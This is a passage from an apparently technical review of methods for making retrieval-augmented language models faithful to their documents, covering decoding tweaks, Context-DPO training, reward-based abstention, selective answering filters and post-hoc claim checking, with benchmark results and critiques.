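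COIECD uses changes in the model's uncertainty to detect conflicts between document and memory, and adjusts the scores accordingly. It did almost no harm on the unedited MuSiQue and SQuAD passages. But on the edited MuSiQue passages, incorrect matches rose to 17.7%, and total errors were higher than with no remedy (34.1% against 32.1%). Researchers are still working on how to avoid harming answers that a model would have got right anyway, which is the subject of *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026).

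RealtimeQA is the closest of the three to the museum's problem, because its facts are recent and its documents are mostly unedited. The opinion prompt helped Llama on RealtimeQA but made little difference to Mistral 7B (52.2% without it, 51.3% with it). The percentages are consistent with a set of only about 113 questions, so a gap of five points is about six answers.

FaithfulRAG, proposed by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, uses the model's memory instead of suppressing it. The model first writes about the question from memory and turns this text into a list of facts. A search then finds the parts of the document closest to those facts. The model answers from these parts, checks whether they are enough, and brings in more of the document if they aren't. On the edited MuSiQue passages, total errors fell from 32.1% to 21.4%, and incorrect matches barely rose. The researchers designed both the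 method and the comparison, and the method needs several extra calls to the model for every question. Still, it was the only method in the table that improved accuracy in every column.

Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the edited MuSiQue passages from 67.8% with the ordinary prompt to 52.7%. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model distrust a conflicting document, which agrees with what Zahraei and colleagues saw in summaries.

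A remedy for obedience to false documents has to be able to push the other way. *When Context Misleads* uses nearly the same formula as context-aware decoding, but the exponent can be positive or negative:

new probability ∝ p(original prompt) × [ p(document only) / p(memory only) ]^λ

A positive λ shifts the model's output towards the document, and a negative λ shifts it towards the model's memory. The sign depends on the user's instruction and on how confident the model's predictions are from each source. The correction switches off when both sources lead to nearly the same next-token prediction, so it doesn't change output that already agrees with the document. The paper reports gains of up to 65.4 points on misleading documents when the user asked for the truth. The method requires five versions of the prompt, including three to get a stable estimate of the model's prediction from memory.

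### Training on faithful and stubborn answers

Training changes the model itself, so unlike prompts and decoding rules, it doesn't have to be applied to every question. Bi and colleagues built a benchmark called ConFiQA by changing facts in generated passages about well-known subjects. In one item, the passages make the footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the head of state of the United States. The question is who leads the country where Moore is a citizen. The reasoning in the "faithful" response leads to Komšić, and the reasoning in the "stubborn" one leads to Charles III.

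Context-DPO trains the model on such pairs with direct preference optimization. For a faithful response f and a stubborn response s, it minimises

−log σ( β × [ log π(f)/π₀(f) − log π(s)/π₀(s) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a copy of the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the faithful response gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

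The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage on the simplest part of ConFiQA, where one fact is false. Fine-tuning used the faithful responses but not the stubborn ones.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with opinion prompt | Fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
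| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect, although its examples showed models following the document. The improvement seems to have come from marking the unfaithful answer as worse. This fits the theory that preference training affects how faithful a model is.

Part of the gain may come from a change in style. A response counts as unfaithful if it contains the original answer, even if it also gives the passage's answer and points out that the passage's answer is false. After training, 64.7% of Llama 2's responses consisted of only the passage's answer, compared with 0.5% before. These answers score well but leave out any explanation or warning that a user might want.

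The training pairs and these test questions also come from the same benchmark. Bi and colleagues report that Context-DPO also beat the other methods on two tests from other sources, one using Natural Questions passages with swapped answers and the other using instructions to treat certain facts as changed. Both still test whether the model accepts a false statement. They found no loss on TruthfulQA, but its questions come without documents, so it can't show whether false documents now mislead the model more easily. The training gives reason to expect that they do, because the preferred response in every pair is false.

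Ju and colleagues offer far more training material of this kind in *Faithfulness-QA*, which has 99,094 examples made from SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program finds the name or date that answers each question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a list of 76,953. In one altered passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette.

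An audit covered 200 examples, all from the SQuAD half. All of them passed the automatic checks, but the checks tested only mechanical properties, such as whether the new name appears in the passage. A printed example from the other half gives Sri Lanka as the "faithful" answer, but the quoted passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. A model trained on many examples like this would learn to contradict its document.

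Ju and colleagues list their main contributions as the data, the program that made them, the list of names and an analysis, so *Faithfulness-QA* provides material for a remedy more than it tests one. Every passage in the dataset is supposed to contain an answer. In experiments by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Llama models trained only on answerable questions learned to answer every question, so the dataset probably needs to be mixed with passages that lack the answer.

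### Rewards for answering and declining

The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what its score measures. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined three search models trained with rewards for outcomes, and found that good task performance didn't directly translate into faithfulness. One model often searched again without reasoning about the documents it had just retrieved. It continued until it ran out of searches and had to answer, and its answer then often didn't follow from its reasoning.

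*FAITH* (2026) rewards a combination of correctness and uncertainty. For Llama 3 8B, this improved precision by 1.5% over fine-tuning alone, compared with 0.7% for a reward based only on correctness. Both gains are small and were measured on datasets like those used in training. Neither reward depends on whether a document supports the answer.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues, who rewarded models for both correct answers and justified abstentions, also trained them on questions that each appeared with two texts, one containing the answer and one lacking it. They took the questions from SQuAD and two multi-step datasets, then tested the models on ConFiQA, which they hadn't used in training. The table gives percentages before and after training for ConFiQA's unedited documents.

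| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Answered with key information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 → 85.8 | 11.8 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 9.1 | 45.9 → 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7 → 85.7 | 18.8 → 6.1 | 23.5 → 8.2 | 19.5 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.6 → 81.3 | 6.2 → 5.1 | 8.2 → 13.7 | 28.2 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76.6 → 79.4 | 17.7 → 7.2 | 5.7 → 13.4 | 43.1 → 18.6 |

Of these trials, this one gives the best evidence that training can reduce errors when the documents are correct, because its test documents were unedited and unlike the training set. Wrong answers more than halved for three of the four models. However, the larger Llama gained only 1.3 points in correct answers, so most of its improvement came from declining to answer more often. For Qwen3 4B, correct answers fell by more than wrong answers did.

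The large drop in the last column further supports the theory that rewards teach models to guess. The effect on contradictions is less clear. With ConFiQA's edited documents, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that followed the document rose from 29.6% to 47.0%, even though the training included no deliberately false documents. About a third of its answers were still wrong when judged against the document.

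The choice of training questions matters as much as the rewards. In another run, every answerable question came from SQuAD and every unanswerable one from the multi-step sets. Llama 3.1 8B then declined 95.6% of the multi-step questions that its documents did answer. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the documents for an answer. Testing only on the same mixture would not have revealed the problem. When trained on matched pairs, the model declined 10.6% of these questions, and its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions stayed close to those from before this training.

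### Choosing which questions to answer

Joren and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a separate program that decides whether to show its answer. The program uses a small judge model's (FLAMe's) label of whether the context is sufficient and the answering model's own estimate that its answer is right. To get this estimate from open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. Commercial models cost too much to query that often, so the researchers asked them for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each.

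A logistic regression uses the signals to estimate the risk of hallucination, and the system declines to answer if the risk exceeds the operator's threshold. A medical service might answer only half of its questions to keep accuracy high, while a shop might prefer to answer nearly all of them.

The method raised the share of correct answers among answered questions by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain over using confidence alone was more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the safest questions, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. The sufficiency label didn't help for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so its confidence was enough to predict most of its errors.

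Declining to answer helps less when the context is sufficient. In the earlier invented system with 1,000 questions, the model gets 10% wrong with sufficient context and 40% wrong without it. Suppose a filter withholds 60% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones.

| Context | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient (700 questions) | 42 of 70 | 63 of 630 |
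| Insufficient (300 questions) | 72 of 120 | 18 of 180 |

With insufficient context, the filter withholds four wrong answers for every right one, but with sufficient context it withholds three right answers for every two wrong ones, because many more of the model's answers are right. Each withheld answer is also a bigger loss to the user when the context is sufficient, because the documents contained the information needed.

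A real filter would probably do worse on the sufficient group than this example assumes. All 700 questions in that group have the same sufficiency label, so the filter can only use the model's confidence to separate good answers from bad, and that confidence may be high for a well-remembered answer such as 18:00.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train models to abstain by replacing some training answers with "I don't know". The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Mistral abstained more and gave fewer correct answers. The later results with matched pairs suggest that the choice of examples and rewards may have been part of the problem, though the models and tests differ.

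### Checking the answer afterwards

Most trials of prompts, training and abstention use questions with short answers, so they can't show whether a method stops a model from adding unsupported claims to a correct answer. Checking the answer after it is generated targets those additions, whatever their cause. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) describes one form of this check, in which the model writes a draft, retrieves evidence for it and revises whatever is inconsistent. A RAG system can compare the draft with the documents it already has, deleting an unsupported claim such as "free on Sundays" and keeping a supported one such as "17:00".

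The benefit of filtering responses depends on the checker. In the validation test by Cheng and colleagues, showing only the responses that GPT-5 passed would have cut the share of ungrounded responses from 21% to 11%, but it would also have withheld 69 responses that people considered grounded.

Deleting individual claims wastes less than withholding whole answers, but it leaves answers less complete. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 2% of claims are unsupported, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the supported ones. The average answer then contains 0.4 unsupported claims and loses about one supported claim. Even if the checker caught every unsupported claim, it would delete more than twice as many supported claims as unsupported ones. An operator could limit the loss by having the system rewrite rejected claims and check them again, but this takes more computation and gives the model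 another chance to make something up.
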